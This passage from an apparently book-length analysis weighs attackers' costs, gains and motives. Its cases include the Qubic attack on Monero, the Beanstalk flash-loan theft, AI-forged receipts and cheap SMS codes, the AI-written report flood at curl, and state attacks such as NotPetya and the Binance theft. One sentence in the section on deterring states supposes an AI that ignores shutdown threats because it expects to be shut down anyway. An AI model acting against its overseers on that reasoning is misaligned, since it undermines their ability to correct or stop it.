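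A designer who considered only those rewards would have expected Qubic to mine honestly. But Qubic had a reason to attack if it valued the publicity at more than $83,000, even if it didn't want Monero to fail.

Estimates of the cost of controlling a majority of Monero's mining power varied widely. The analyst in The Block put it at $7,000 to $10,000 a day, while Traders Union's *Qubic hacks Monero* repeated a figure of $75 million a day. By Budish's reasoning, honest miners spend about what they earn, so matching them would have cost roughly $130,000 a day before counting any newly mined coins. The $75 million figure only makes sense if it includes buying the machines, which an attacker could have used or resold afterwards.

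### Prices after an attack

Nakamoto's argument that a greedy attacker would rather mine honestly needs attacks to lower the currency's price. They haven't done so consistently.

| Event | Price afterwards |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | Fell |
| Litecoin Cash, July 2019 | Stayed fairly stable |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | Rose |
| Monero, Qubic's announcement in August 2025 | Down 6% in a day |
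| Monero, 18 blocks replaced in September 2025 | Rose 6% |

The first fall in value, which Rekt puts at more than 50%, is the best evidence for Nakamoto's argument. But bitcoin was also losing value in mid-2018, so the attack may not explain the whole fall.

Monero's price fell from $321 in late July to $252 when Qubic announced its takeover, including a 13.5% drop in the week before the announcement, as Australia News (2025) reported. The price was back to $311 by mid-September, and from August 1 to October 17 it fell by only 1.0%. Ivancheglo had predicted that the price would hold up because people who wanted anonymity had no alternative.

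Miners didn't abandon Monero either. Its computing power was about 5 billion calculations a second during the campaign and 7.17 billion in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026).

If prices usually recover, a thief's coins keep their value and double-spending is cheaper than Nakamoto hoped. A short seller profits less, since a bet against Monero would have made money in early August but very little by October. A saboteur who wants to destroy a currency may also fail. But these attacks were all brief or partial, and a long shutdown might affect prices very differently.

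### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum has rarely confiscated anyone's stake. It slashed roughly 500 validators between the start of its proof-of-stake chain in December 2020 and September 2025, when more than a million were active. Nearly all of the slashings seem to have been accidents. Typically, an operator ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to have a backup, and the machines signed conflicting messages. In September 2025, a maintenance mistake of this kind cost about 40 validators part of their stake.

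In April 2023, an Ethereum validator deliberately signed two different blocks for the same position in the record, which allowed its operators to take about $25 million from automated traders. The network slashed the validator, but its whole deposit of 32 ETH was worth less than $60,000, so the theft would have been profitable even if the operators had lost all of it. American prosecutors charged two brothers in 2024, and their first trial ended in 2025 without a verdict.

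This theft exploited software that validators use to sell space in their blocks, and it didn't reverse any final payments. Ethereum's guarantee against double-spending depends on slashing a third of all stake if someone makes it finalize two conflicting blocks. Nobody has done that yet, so slashing on that scale has never happened.

### Borrowed votes

Many blockchain projects let users vote on how to spend shared funds, with more votes for those who deposit more money. In April 2022, an attacker used this voting system to rob Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum that issued a stablecoin. The attacker deposited about $1 billion borrowed through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The deposit gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to approve a proposal, submitted the day before, to send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker.

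After repaying the loan, the attacker kept nearly $80 million. Borrowing the votes for a few seconds cost only the loan fees, whereas buying them would have tied up a large sum in a project that the attack was about to ruin. A rule that new deposits can't vote until the next day would have made flash loans useless for this attack.

Beanstalk put its total losses at about $182 million, over $100 million more than the attacker gained. An estimate based on the attacker's gain would have left out more than half of the damage, all of which a saboteur would have counted as success.

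### Why nobody has rewritten Bitcoin's record

Bitcoin has never suffered a successful majority attack, although some people have been in a position to try. In 2014, the mining pool GHash.io passed 51% of the network's computing power. Users threatened to leave, and it promised to stay below 40%. In 2019, after a hacker stole $40 million in bitcoin from Binance, the exchange's chief executive considered recruiting large pools to reverse the theft, but dropped the idea.

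These decisions fit the view that Bitcoin's incentives work, since GHash.io would have lost members and future income by attacking. Fear of legal action could also explain them. Moroz and colleagues note that most exchanges ask customers for their legal names and tax numbers, so a double-spender risks a lawsuit.

Perhaps few people who could attack Bitcoin have wanted to. A contributor to the forum thread *Qubic attack on Monero* (2025) estimated that keeping up an attack would cost $10 billion a year, which is less than 10% of revenue for about 40 governments. If that is roughly right, cost alone doesn't explain why no government has done it.

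Each of these explanations predicts the same absence of attacks, so the absence is not evidence for one over another. Records of planned but abandoned attacks would be more useful, but attackers have little reason to publish them.

The list of attacks on small currencies also depends on how closely people were watching. The Reorg Tracker closely monitored 20 blockchains and detected 18 double-spends in about seven months, including those worth $10 and $30. Smaller attacks before that period could easily have gone unnoticed.

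Loss statistics are even less suited to counting saboteurs. Like the simulated contract thefts, they are measured in money, so they may omit an attack that shuts a system down but steals nothing. When they include destroyed funds, such as those burned in the attack on Nobitex, the total doesn't separate them from stolen funds.

In November 2026, attackers reportedly took control of about 64,000 Bitcoin mining machines and redirected them to another pool, but the machines didn't find a block (Smith, 2026, *64,000 Bitcoin Miners Redirected to OCEAN, but No Block Found*). A tally of stolen bitcoin would record this attack as zero, even though the attackers gained control of mining machines without buying or renting them.

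## Audits and fraud controls in practice

Attacks on blockchains are few, and the attackers rarely explain themselves. Tax offices have better evidence about what deters people because they deal with millions of taxpayers a year and can sometimes choose at random whom to audit and compare the results.

### Whether taxpayers behave like profit-seekers

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues analysed an experiment on over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax office thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and audited none of the others. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit.

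The audits found that taxpayers hid about 0.3% of the income that someone else had already reported to the tax office, such as wages reported by employers or interest reported by banks. They hid more than a third of the income that nobody else reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Taxpayers hid only about 2% of their total income, because others had reported about 95% of it.

People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year. Letters warning of an audit also made people declare more, and the effect was larger when the letter said an audit was certain than when it gave a 50% chance. Neither audits nor letters changed how much people declared of the income that employers and banks reported, since people were hiding almost none of it.

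This is roughly what the profit model predicts. The same people were honest about their wages and much less honest about income that nobody else could confirm, and they became more honest when they thought detection was more likely. But auditors found nothing wrong with more than half of the self-reported income, even though most returns never get a thorough audit. The auditors may have missed some cheating, such as work paid in cash. Even allowing for that, many people seem to pass up profitable chances to cheat, so a tax office that assumes they take every one will overestimate fraud.

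The profit model is less accurate about the effect of larger punishments. Becker doubted that doubling a punishment would make up for halving the chance of detection, and later research supports him. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that the severity of the punishment does. Making long prison sentences longer seemed to deter very little.

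A person who files one false claim will probably get away with it and may never think about the fine. Someone who uses AI to file 10,000 false claims can expect the insurer to detect about 400. The model's averages may therefore describe an automated cheat better than they describe the ordinary people economists had in mind. A heavy fine might also deter the automated cheat more than it deters ordinary people, provided it can be collected.

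### Receipts and damage photos

Many controls rarely catch anyone but deter people who would gain only a little, because each attempt takes time. Requiring receipts for expenses is one example. Forging a receipt used to take some skill with image-editing software and perhaps an hour's work for a $40 dinner. An AI image generator can produce one in seconds, including realistic creases and stains.

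AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of fraudulent documents in September, compared with none the year before. This vendor's figure doesn't show that fraud increased, because the share would have risen just as much if people who already faked receipts had switched from editing photos to using AI. It also leaves out any fake receipts the software did not detect.

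Companies have responded by using AI to look for signs of forgery, which sets detection software against forgery software. The Danish results suggest that getting records from a third party is a more robust solution. An employer who gets the record of a meal from the card company does not need to judge the receipt, just as the tax office does not need to trust a taxpayer's account of their wages. Insurers often lack this option because no third party records, for example, what a customer's bumper looked like before the accident.

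### Accounts, phone numbers and puzzles

Many websites text a code to each new user to check that the account belongs to someone with a phone. Criminals get around this by renting phone numbers from sellers who keep thousands of SIM cards in racks of machines. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these codes in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

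The researchers collected a year of prices from four sellers. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that a throwaway number typically cost less than 30 cents. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives average prices of 8 cents for a Facebook account, 10 cents for Instagram and 12 cents for Amazon. The University of Cambridge says codes for American and British accounts cost almost as little as Russian ones. In Japan and Australia they cost several dollars, because SIM cards are more expensive there and buyers have to show photo ID.

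The price difference matters to a profit-seeker. Suppose a shop gives each new customer a $3 voucher. Someone who can open accounts for 10 cents makes $2.90 on each, while someone who has to pay $4 loses $1. Another industry's rules about selling SIM cards protect the shop, though the shop has probably never considered them.

But some buyers, such as those hoping to influence an election, don't need their fake accounts to make money. The researchers compared prices before 61 national elections and found that codes for WhatsApp and Telegram became more expensive as the vote approached. Both apps can show users' phone numbers, so a local number makes a fake account more convincing. Ten thousand accounts cost about $1,000 at 10 cents each and $40,000 at $4, and a government or a well-funded campaign could afford either.

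These prices are the best available measurements of what a fake account costs, but they don't show how many accounts people bought. The codes are cheap because of SIM cards and the machines that hold them, not because of AI. AI reduces the cost of the next step, which is writing posts and messages for the accounts.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots, were never expensive to get past. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) found that services employing people in low-wage countries charged about $1 per thousand solutions. By 2023, software could solve most common puzzles faster and more accurately than people could. The cost per attempt therefore fell below a tenth of a cent, which matters only to an attacker who earns almost nothing per attempt.

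CAPTCHAs burden honest visitors far more than spammers. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, a million visitors lose about 2,800 hours in total, while a spammer at 2010 prices could buy a million solutions for $1,000.

Recent figures on bot traffic come mostly from companies that sell protection against it. DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% let all ten in, according to Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. This is weak evidence about fraud, because a site that lets a test bot read a page may still stop it from opening an account. The company also says AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, but those requests could include some from assistants that log in with their owners' permission.

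Akamai, another vendor, reports that scammers have their fake shopping sites running again within hours of a takedown (Pogorelec, 2026, *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown*). If that is typical, a takedown is hardly a penalty, because it costs the scammer only a few hours of sales.

### Bug reports to curl

The best-documented flood happened to curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its developers estimate that there are about thirty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From 2019, the project paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, describes what followed with unusual candor in *The pressure* and other posts on the same blog.

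The scheme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or roughly $1,150 each. If a careful report takes $200 worth of a researcher's time, the researcher breaks even when about one report in six is right. If AI writes the report for $1, one in 1,150 is enough. Both costs are invented, but the share of submissions that described real flaws did fall, from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. The volunteers had to read more than twenty reports to find one real flaw, up from six or seven.

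curl's bug bounty had always attracted people hoping for easy money. Stenberg found in one count, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, that 65.3% of reports weren't about a bug. But worthless reports now looked serious, and disproving one could take hours.

curl tried to impose penalties first. According to the technology news site LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. With F close to zero and c close to zero, the only term left to change was g, and curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

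Reports fell at once. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform used by many reward schemes, to the code-sharing site GitHub. Some people may not have found the new address. Stenberg suspected that the money had been a large part of the problem. Yet HackerOne's figures showed that other free software projects that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no real increase in reports over the same year, so money can't be the whole reason that curl was hit so much harder.

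In March, curl returned to HackerOne without the rewards, which was a fairer test. Stenberg (2026) wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos*, that the worthless reports had not come back and that many good ones were arriving instead. Before mid-year, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. About 15% to 16% of the reports described real flaws, according to daily.dev's summary of the April post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*.

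For every 100 reports the project received in 2025, fewer than five described real vulnerabilities. In the same length of time in 2026, it received 200, and about 30 were real. The project was learning of at least six times as many flaws, but the number of reports that did not describe vulnerabilities had also grown, from about 95 to 170, and these were now long, detailed and plausible. Stenberg described working through the list nearly all day, every day, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

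Removing the reward may have driven away the people who wanted money, but it can't explain all of the improvement, because AI tools also became much better that spring at finding flaws. It didn't reduce the total number of reports, since the newcomers were working unpaid. Some presumably wanted recognition, to test a product, or to help. These motives belong in v in the attacker's sum, although these people weren't attackers. In his weekly email of April 11, 2026, Stenberg said that more than twenty other projects had told him of the same trend. He said it seemed to have contributed to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, deciding to pause its payments.

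### A conference flooded with papers

A flood needn't involve anything false. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chooses papers by having experts read them. Writing a paper that solves an important problem used to take months and usually required understanding the problem. AI has removed both requirements. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains why the committee changed the rules for 2027 and includes figures from other conferences that had already received their submissions.

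| Conference | Change from the 2026 edition to the 2027 edition |
|---|---|
| SODA (algorithms) | Up 50% |
| ITCS (theoretical computer science) | Up 66% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | Up from 20,000 to 60,000 |

The STOC committee limited each author to five papers, published every submission under its authors' real names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's public submissions page listed 1,665 papers for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years.

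The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, so the limit of five papers per author may have prevented a larger increase. But it can't have constrained most people much, since a thousand authors working alone could submit 5,000 papers without breaking it. ICLR was stricter with newcomers, allowing one paper from anyone who had never published at a major conference in the field and 20 from everybody else, and its submissions still tripled.

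STOC received 1,665 papers before the videos were due. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, each video had to be 20 to 30 minutes long and show a listed author presenting in person. The committee would treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Authors could use AI for the slides but not for the talk. This restores some of the work that AI had removed, because someone with five AI-written papers has to learn five proofs well enough to explain them to experts.

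Honest authors have to make videos as well, but most could already explain their work. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, so members may skip any of them. They can also reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The arrangement resembles an audit that checks few cases but penalizes failures heavily. Authors can't escape the penalty by changing their names as easily as people banned by curl can, because a reputation in a small field takes years to build.

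### Which responses would stop a saboteur

None of these people were trying to bring down the system they overloaded, but somebody could do so cheaply. Suppose a project can review ten reports a week, and each review takes $100 worth of volunteers' time. A saboteur could spend $200 to have AI write 200 plausible reports at $1 each, which would bury the real ones for a week.

| Response | Does it stop someone who wants to jam the system? | Who bears the cost |
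|---|---|---|
| Deposit, lost if the submission is worthless | Yes, if it pays for the review | Honest people who make mistakes or can't easily pay |
| Limit per verified person | Only if identities are expensive | Prolific contributors, and people without documents |
| AI check of every submission | Only if checking is cheaper than submitting | Honest people whom the check rejects |
| Closing the channel | No, since this is what the saboteur wants | Everyone who relied on it |

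A small deposit deters someone who wants money. A report with a 1% chance of earning $1,150 is worth $11.50, so a $12 deposit would make it unprofitable. The saboteur would accept losing $12 on each of the week's 200 reports, or $2,400 in total. A $100 deposit would raise the total to $20,000, which a rich saboteur might also pay, but the forfeited deposits would then cover the cost of reviewing the reports. A deposit as large as the cost of review works even if it deters no one, as long as the project can find enough qualified reviewers quickly, which a project like curl probably can't.

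Stenberg has rejected an entry fee for now. Collecting small payments from many countries is a lot of work, some payers would demand their money back, and the fee would keep out people with real flaws to report. He said curl might eventually have to charge one.

The strength of a per-person limit depends on how much it costs to get another identity. If each account is allowed five reports, the saboteur needs 40 accounts. These cost $4 at 10 cents each, but might cost $160 where sellers must check photo ID. If the project could verify that each account belonged to a different person, the saboteur would need 40 accomplices, which AI can't supply. STOC's use of public names has a similar effect. Outsiders who wanted to jam the conference would need hundreds of apparently real researchers, each willing to appear on camera.

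Using AI to check every submission is a poor substitute for a penalty, even though it raises q for every case at once. In the insurance example, if nobody could collect a fine, software that caught 90% of AI-made forgeries would still leave the forger an average profit of $98 per claim. With the penalty in place, catching about 5% was enough to make forgery unprofitable. The software will also flag some honest customers. If it wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 honest claims, a thousand customers will have to prove that their accidents happened.

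Defense against a saboteur depends on whether a submission takes more money or time to make than to check. An insurer that spends 50 cents to check a $2 forgery can outlast a flood of them, but curl's volunteers can't outlast a flood of reports that take seconds to write and hours to check. One way to reverse this imbalance is to make the sender do part of the checking. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts, Stenberg asks for a script that triggers the flaw, which developers can run to see whether the problem is real. They can quickly dismiss reports that fail this test, whatever the sender's motive. The script doesn't help with flaws that are real but trivial, and AI tools have become good at finding these in combinations of settings that nobody would ever use.

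curl never closed its channel, because its users would then have lost the warnings along with the noise. In October 2026, it did almost the reverse. Flaws of low or medium severity, which are over 90% of what it receives, must now go straight to a public page where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg expects the same amount of work per report but hopes to share it among more people. The price is that attackers can read about each flaw before the repaired version is out, so some of the cost of the flood has moved from a few exhausted volunteers to everyone who uses the program.

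## State attacks on banks, exchanges and companies

The people who flooded curl with reports had no government behind them. A state can spend years preparing an attack, refuse to extradite its hackers, and pursue aims that bring in no money. These differences affect the cost it can bear (c), the penalty it faces (F) and the value it puts on disruption (v), so a guarantee designed against private criminals can fail in several ways against a state.

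### Nobitex and the coins nobody can spend

On June 17, 2025, hackers took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and threw the money away. They sent the coins to blockchain addresses containing an insult to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military (Weiss, *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million*, 2025).

A blockchain address works like an account number, and whoever has its secret key can spend the coins in it. Software normally picks a key at random and calculates the address from it. Someone who wants an address with a particular phrase has to keep generating keys until one produces it. The phrase in this case had 18 characters, and each character in a Bitcoin address has 58 possible values, so the search would take more than 10³¹ attempts, or over a trillion years at a trillion attempts per second.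 The hackers almost certainly made up the addresses without having any keys, so they can't spend the coins either.

A group called Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility and accused Nobitex of financing terrorism and evading sanctions. It also claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. A researcher at Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told Weiss that the group had repeatedly been linked to Israeli operatives. Israel and Iran had been exchanging missile strikes for days, so Israel had a motive, but there is no public proof that it ordered the attack.

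The hackers kept none of the money, so g was zero and only v can explain the attack. The coins they gave up are also a rare clue to the size of v. Nobitex would have lost $90 million whether the hackers kept the money or destroyed it. By destroying it, they gained only a clearer political message and perhaps a lower risk of being traced. If they could have turned half the coins into cash, they gave up $45 million for those benefits, which came in addition to whatever the damage itself was worth to them.

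Nobitex said it held most of its assets in cold wallets, which store keys offline, and that the hack didn't affect them. Cold wallets limit the loss from a single break-in, whether the intruder wants to spend the coins or destroy them.

### NotPetya

In June 2017, a program called NotPetya scrambled files on computers in at least 64 countries and displayed a ransom demand. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a decision of the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, describes how NotPetya reached Merck, an American drug company.

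By mid-April 2017, hackers had broken into a Ukrainian firm that made M.E.Doc, a program companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. They hid a back door in the program's updates, which Merck's server in Ukraine downloaded automatically. On June 27, the NotPetya malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers in 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck put its losses at over $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

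Victims of NotPetya paid thousands of dollars in ransom within hours, but the attackers had no working key to send them. NotPetya failed as extortion, since the ransoms were tiny compared with the losses of even one victim. The attack makes sense only if the attackers valued the disruption, and the ransom demand helped to disguise that motive.

The United States, Britain and several allies blamed Russia's military for the NotPetya attack in 2018, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers in 2020. Russia denies responsibility. Consultants for Merck's insurers concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Merck and the insurers disputed this point, and the court decided the case without resolving it.

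The attackers couldn't control where NotPetya spread. In Russia, it infected a leading bank, a steel company and Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer. Some victims recovered partly through luck. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network using a copy of essential records that survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline. A company can get the same protection by deliberately keeping a copy offline.

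### Whether insurers pay for a state's attack

Merck had 26 policies that insured its property, including data, against "all risks". Each excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Eight insurers were still disputing the claim when it reached the appeals court, with about $700 million at stake. They argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will.

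The judges rejected this argument in May 2023. Courts read insurance exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required military action. An attack on a company that sold accounting software to ordinary businesses didn't qualify, regardless of who ordered it. The lower court had also said that the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common and could have rewritten the exclusion.

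The law firm Kennedys argues in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the decision to limit the exclusion to "traditional" warfare was wrong because it reads a new condition into the policy and ignores the word "hostile". The phrase "in time of peace or war" gives this objection some force, since it shows that the exclusion can apply without a war. But the appeal judges held that the exclusion requires military action, and the phrase doesn't show otherwise. Merck and the food company Mondelez, which had a similar dispute, both settled with their insurers, according to Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional*.

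Insurers can estimate the cost of theft from past claims, since thieves usually strike one victim at a time. A state that wants to disrupt another country may try to hit everybody at once, and then the claims all arrive together. Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, gives this as a reason for the rules Lloyd's of London introduced for cyber policies in 2022. Lloyd's is a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance. Some syndicates thought they would lose business to insurers elsewhere who didn't have to follow the rules, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024).

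Turk sorts the clauses that syndicates use into types. Suppose a state's attack on Ukraine's computers disrupts the whole country, and the malware also wipes computers in an insured company's American offices. The first four types treat the American loss as follows.

| Clause | If the attack isn't part of a war | If the attack is part of a war |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Type 2 | Excluded | Excluded |
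| Type 3 | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Type 4 | Not excluded | Not excluded |

When a peacetime attack doesn't seriously disrupt any country, type 1 still excludes the loss, but type 2 doesn't. Since July 2024, Lloyd's has barred syndicates from selling cyber policies without a suitable clause. Since January 2025, it has barred them from using type 4, though they may sell separate cover for wartime attacks.

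Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* says that under these clauses the insurer usually has to determine whether a state sponsored the attack. It also says nobody has yet tested how long a country's disruption must last before an exclusion applies.

A broader war exclusion may make it less important who carried out an attack. In July 2026, an English court dismissed an insurance claim over the 2022 sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines. The law firm Stewarts puts the claim at €580 million. Nobody has formally admitted responsibility, as another firm, Edwin Coe, notes, but the policies excluded damage resulting even "indirectly" from war. Simmons & Simmons' *War risks exclusions and causation* (2026) explains that this wording required a weaker causal link than courts usually look for.

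An insurance exclusion for state attacks leaves the loss with the victims without deterring the state. The victims then have more reason to keep offline copies, but they may not be able to afford the damage if those copies fail.

### North Korea's thefts

North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency to raise money for their government. A designer who planned for ordinary thieves would therefore have guessed their motive correctly, but would have underestimated how long they could prepare and overestimated how much they had to fear from the police.

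On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea rejected the accusation. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises Binance's account of how the hackers did it.

In June, a developer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who was on the team. In September, another engineer, who was job hunting, interviewed online with the "CEO" of a fake company and downloaded malicious code. On October 20, the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they started moving coins. They drained 233 million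 units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, and the transfers went on for nearly four hours.

The FBI's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024) had already warned publicly that even people who knew a lot about security could fall for this technique.

If 50 people worked on the theft for five months at $10,000 a month each, it cost $2.5 million. About $2.9 billion was later frozen, seized or returned, leaving $3.4 billion. If the thieves could keep all of that, the attempt would have broken even on average with a 1 in 1,360 chance of success. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Even if each of those had also cost $2.5 million, the 58 attempts would have cost $145 million, about 4% of the $3.4 billion.

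A private gang might also raise $2.5 million, but its members would risk prison for years afterwards. North Korea is unlikely to hand over hackers who work for its government, so F is close to zero for them even when investigators identify the group within days, though investigators can still go after the money.

By November 23, the United States had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Freezing coins keeps them from the thieves, but returning them to the owner takes longer. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million in early December, about 1% of that total, as the first major recovery. By then Binance had replaced all the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance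 Heist*.

The thieves moved the rest quickly. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) cites Elliptic's finding that they had used about 12,000 wallets and switched to a new one every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought they were using ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. But moving money quickly doesn't guarantee a profit, and Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that in late November $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack.

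North Korea may not bear the risk of a freeze for long. A researcher who has followed its hackers for years told Greig that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen coins straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If the coins are frozen after that, the launderers take the loss. Freezes could still reduce what North Korea gets for coins it steals later, because launderers who expect to lose coins should offer less for them. A launderer willing to pay $80 for $100 of safe coins should pay no more than about $40 if half are likely to be frozen.

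So far this hasn't stopped the thefts from growing. Chainalysis, another tracing firm, attributed $660.5 million in thefts to North Korea in 2023 and $1.34 billion in 2024, according to The Record. The total from 2021 through 2026 is more than $13 billion, and Binance accounts for nearly half of it. A separate scheme called FaceStealer, which exploits trust in video calls, took over $400 million in 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea’s Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency* (2026).

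### Germany's forged pounds

States could outspend private criminals long before computers existed. In 1939, German officials began planning to forge British banknotes and drop them over Britain from aircraft, hoping people would stop trusting the pound. The project stalled, but the SS restarted it in 1942 at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. It became known as Operation Bernhard after Bernhard Krüger, the officer in charge.

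British notes were easy to print, with black lettering on one side of white paper and a design that had barely changed for almost a century. Copying them well was harder, because a forger needed the right paper, a convincing watermark and plausible serial numbers. The Germans spent months on the paper and found they had to use worn rags, because new cloth looked wrong under ultraviolet light. They also worked out how the Bank of England numbered its notes.

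A private forger couldn't have recovered costs like these. Suppose the preparation cost £500,000. A forger who could pass only £50,000 of notes before being caught would lose £450,000, while a state that printed £100 million of notes would have spent only 0.5% of their face value on preparation. Germany also spent less than the work would normally have cost, because it forced about 140 Jewish prisoners to do it under threat of death.

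By 1945 they had produced notes with a face value of about £130 million, many of them too poor to use. Germany used the forgeries to pay spies and buy goods abroad, and never dropped them over Britain. It therefore needed people to go on accepting British notes, whereas a saboteur would have wanted people to reject them.

The Bank of England noticed the forgeries in 1943, when a returned note had the same number as one it had already paid out on. Better paper could not have got a forgery past this check, because the Bank was comparing the note with its own records. But the check worked only after a note came back to London, and by then someone had already accepted it.

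The Bank stopped issuing notes above £5 that year and later withdrew those in circulation. In 1945 it added a metal thread to the £5 note, and it withdrew the older version the following year. These changes and Germany's defeat limited the damage, but the public went without larger notes for nearly two decades, until the Bank issued a £10 note again in 1964. Germany's responsibility is beyond doubt, since surviving prisoners described the work and divers later recovered forged notes from an Austrian lake.

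### Two kinds of state attacker

The gap between what attackers could keep and what victims lost helps to separate the states that wanted money from those that wanted damage.

| Case | What the attackers could keep | Loss | Evidence of a state's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobitex | Nothing | Over $90 million | Reported links to Israel |
| NotPetya | Thousands of dollars | Over $1.4 billion at Merck alone | Several governments blame Russia, which denies it |
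| Binance | At most about $3.4 billion | About $6.3 billion | The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it |
| Forged pounds | Goods and spies' services, with no reliable total | Mainly the cost of replacing the notes | Testimony and recovered notes |

A state that wants money still weighs the cost of an attack against what it expects to steal. If an attempt costs $2.5 million and has a 2% chance of success, a successful theft must bring in $125 million for the attacker to break even on average. If an exchange never leaves more than $100 million within reach of one break-in, the attacker loses an average of $500,000 per attempt. North Korea might then look for an exchange with more money in reach, which would help the first exchange but not the industry.

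The same cap might not deter a state that wants damage, since Predatory Sparrow could have made its point by burning $9 million in coins instead of $90 million. A defender can reduce v by making damage easier to repair. For example, a company that can restore its files in a day is a less attractive target for an attack like NotPetya. But an exchange that has lost its coins can't restore them from a backup.

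Thieves also have an interest in the system they steal from. North Korea needs buyers for its stolen coins, so it would lose money if people abandoned cryptocurrency. Nakamoto expected a greedy attacker to have roughly this incentive, which is the reverse of the motive for a Goldfinger attack. The incentive does little to protect Binance, though, because the market can survive very large thefts.

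A defender can't assume a state will always want the same thing. American officials blame North Korea for a 2014 attack on Sony Pictures in retaliation for *The Interview*, a film that mocked its leader. *Guidance on the North Korean Cyber Threat*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, says the hackers stole data, threatened staff and damaged thousands of computers. A government can also change its aim partway through an operation, as Germany did.

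### What might deter a state

A state can't be jailed, but other states can retaliate against it, expose it or cut off its access to trade and finance. These threats deter a state only if attacking makes the losses more likely. Israel and Iran were already bombing each other when someone attacked Nobitex, and Britain was already at war with Germany, so the threat of retaliation could add little deterrence. The threat of a shutdown likewise does little to deter an AI that expects to be shut down anyway.

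Sanctions on North Korea have the same weakness. In a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States, Japan and South Korea promised to sanction North Korean hackers. But North Korea already faces heavy sanctions and has little foreign trade left to lose. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that American officials worry about its reliance on cybercrime to evade sanctions and obtain foreign currency. If it does rely on cybercrime for this, tighter sanctions could make stolen money more valuable to it.

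Public blame has not stopped North Korea's thefts. The FBI blamed the country within weeks of the Sony attack, and American prosecutors charged one of its programmers in 2018, yet the thefts grew. They might have grown faster without the publicity, but nobody can observe that. Some attackers do try to avoid blame. NotPetya's creators disguised it as extortion, and the Binance hackers destroyed their tools as they went. They may have feared exposure, or only wanted to slow down the people responding. Predatory Sparrow, on the other hand, wanted publicity for its attacks.

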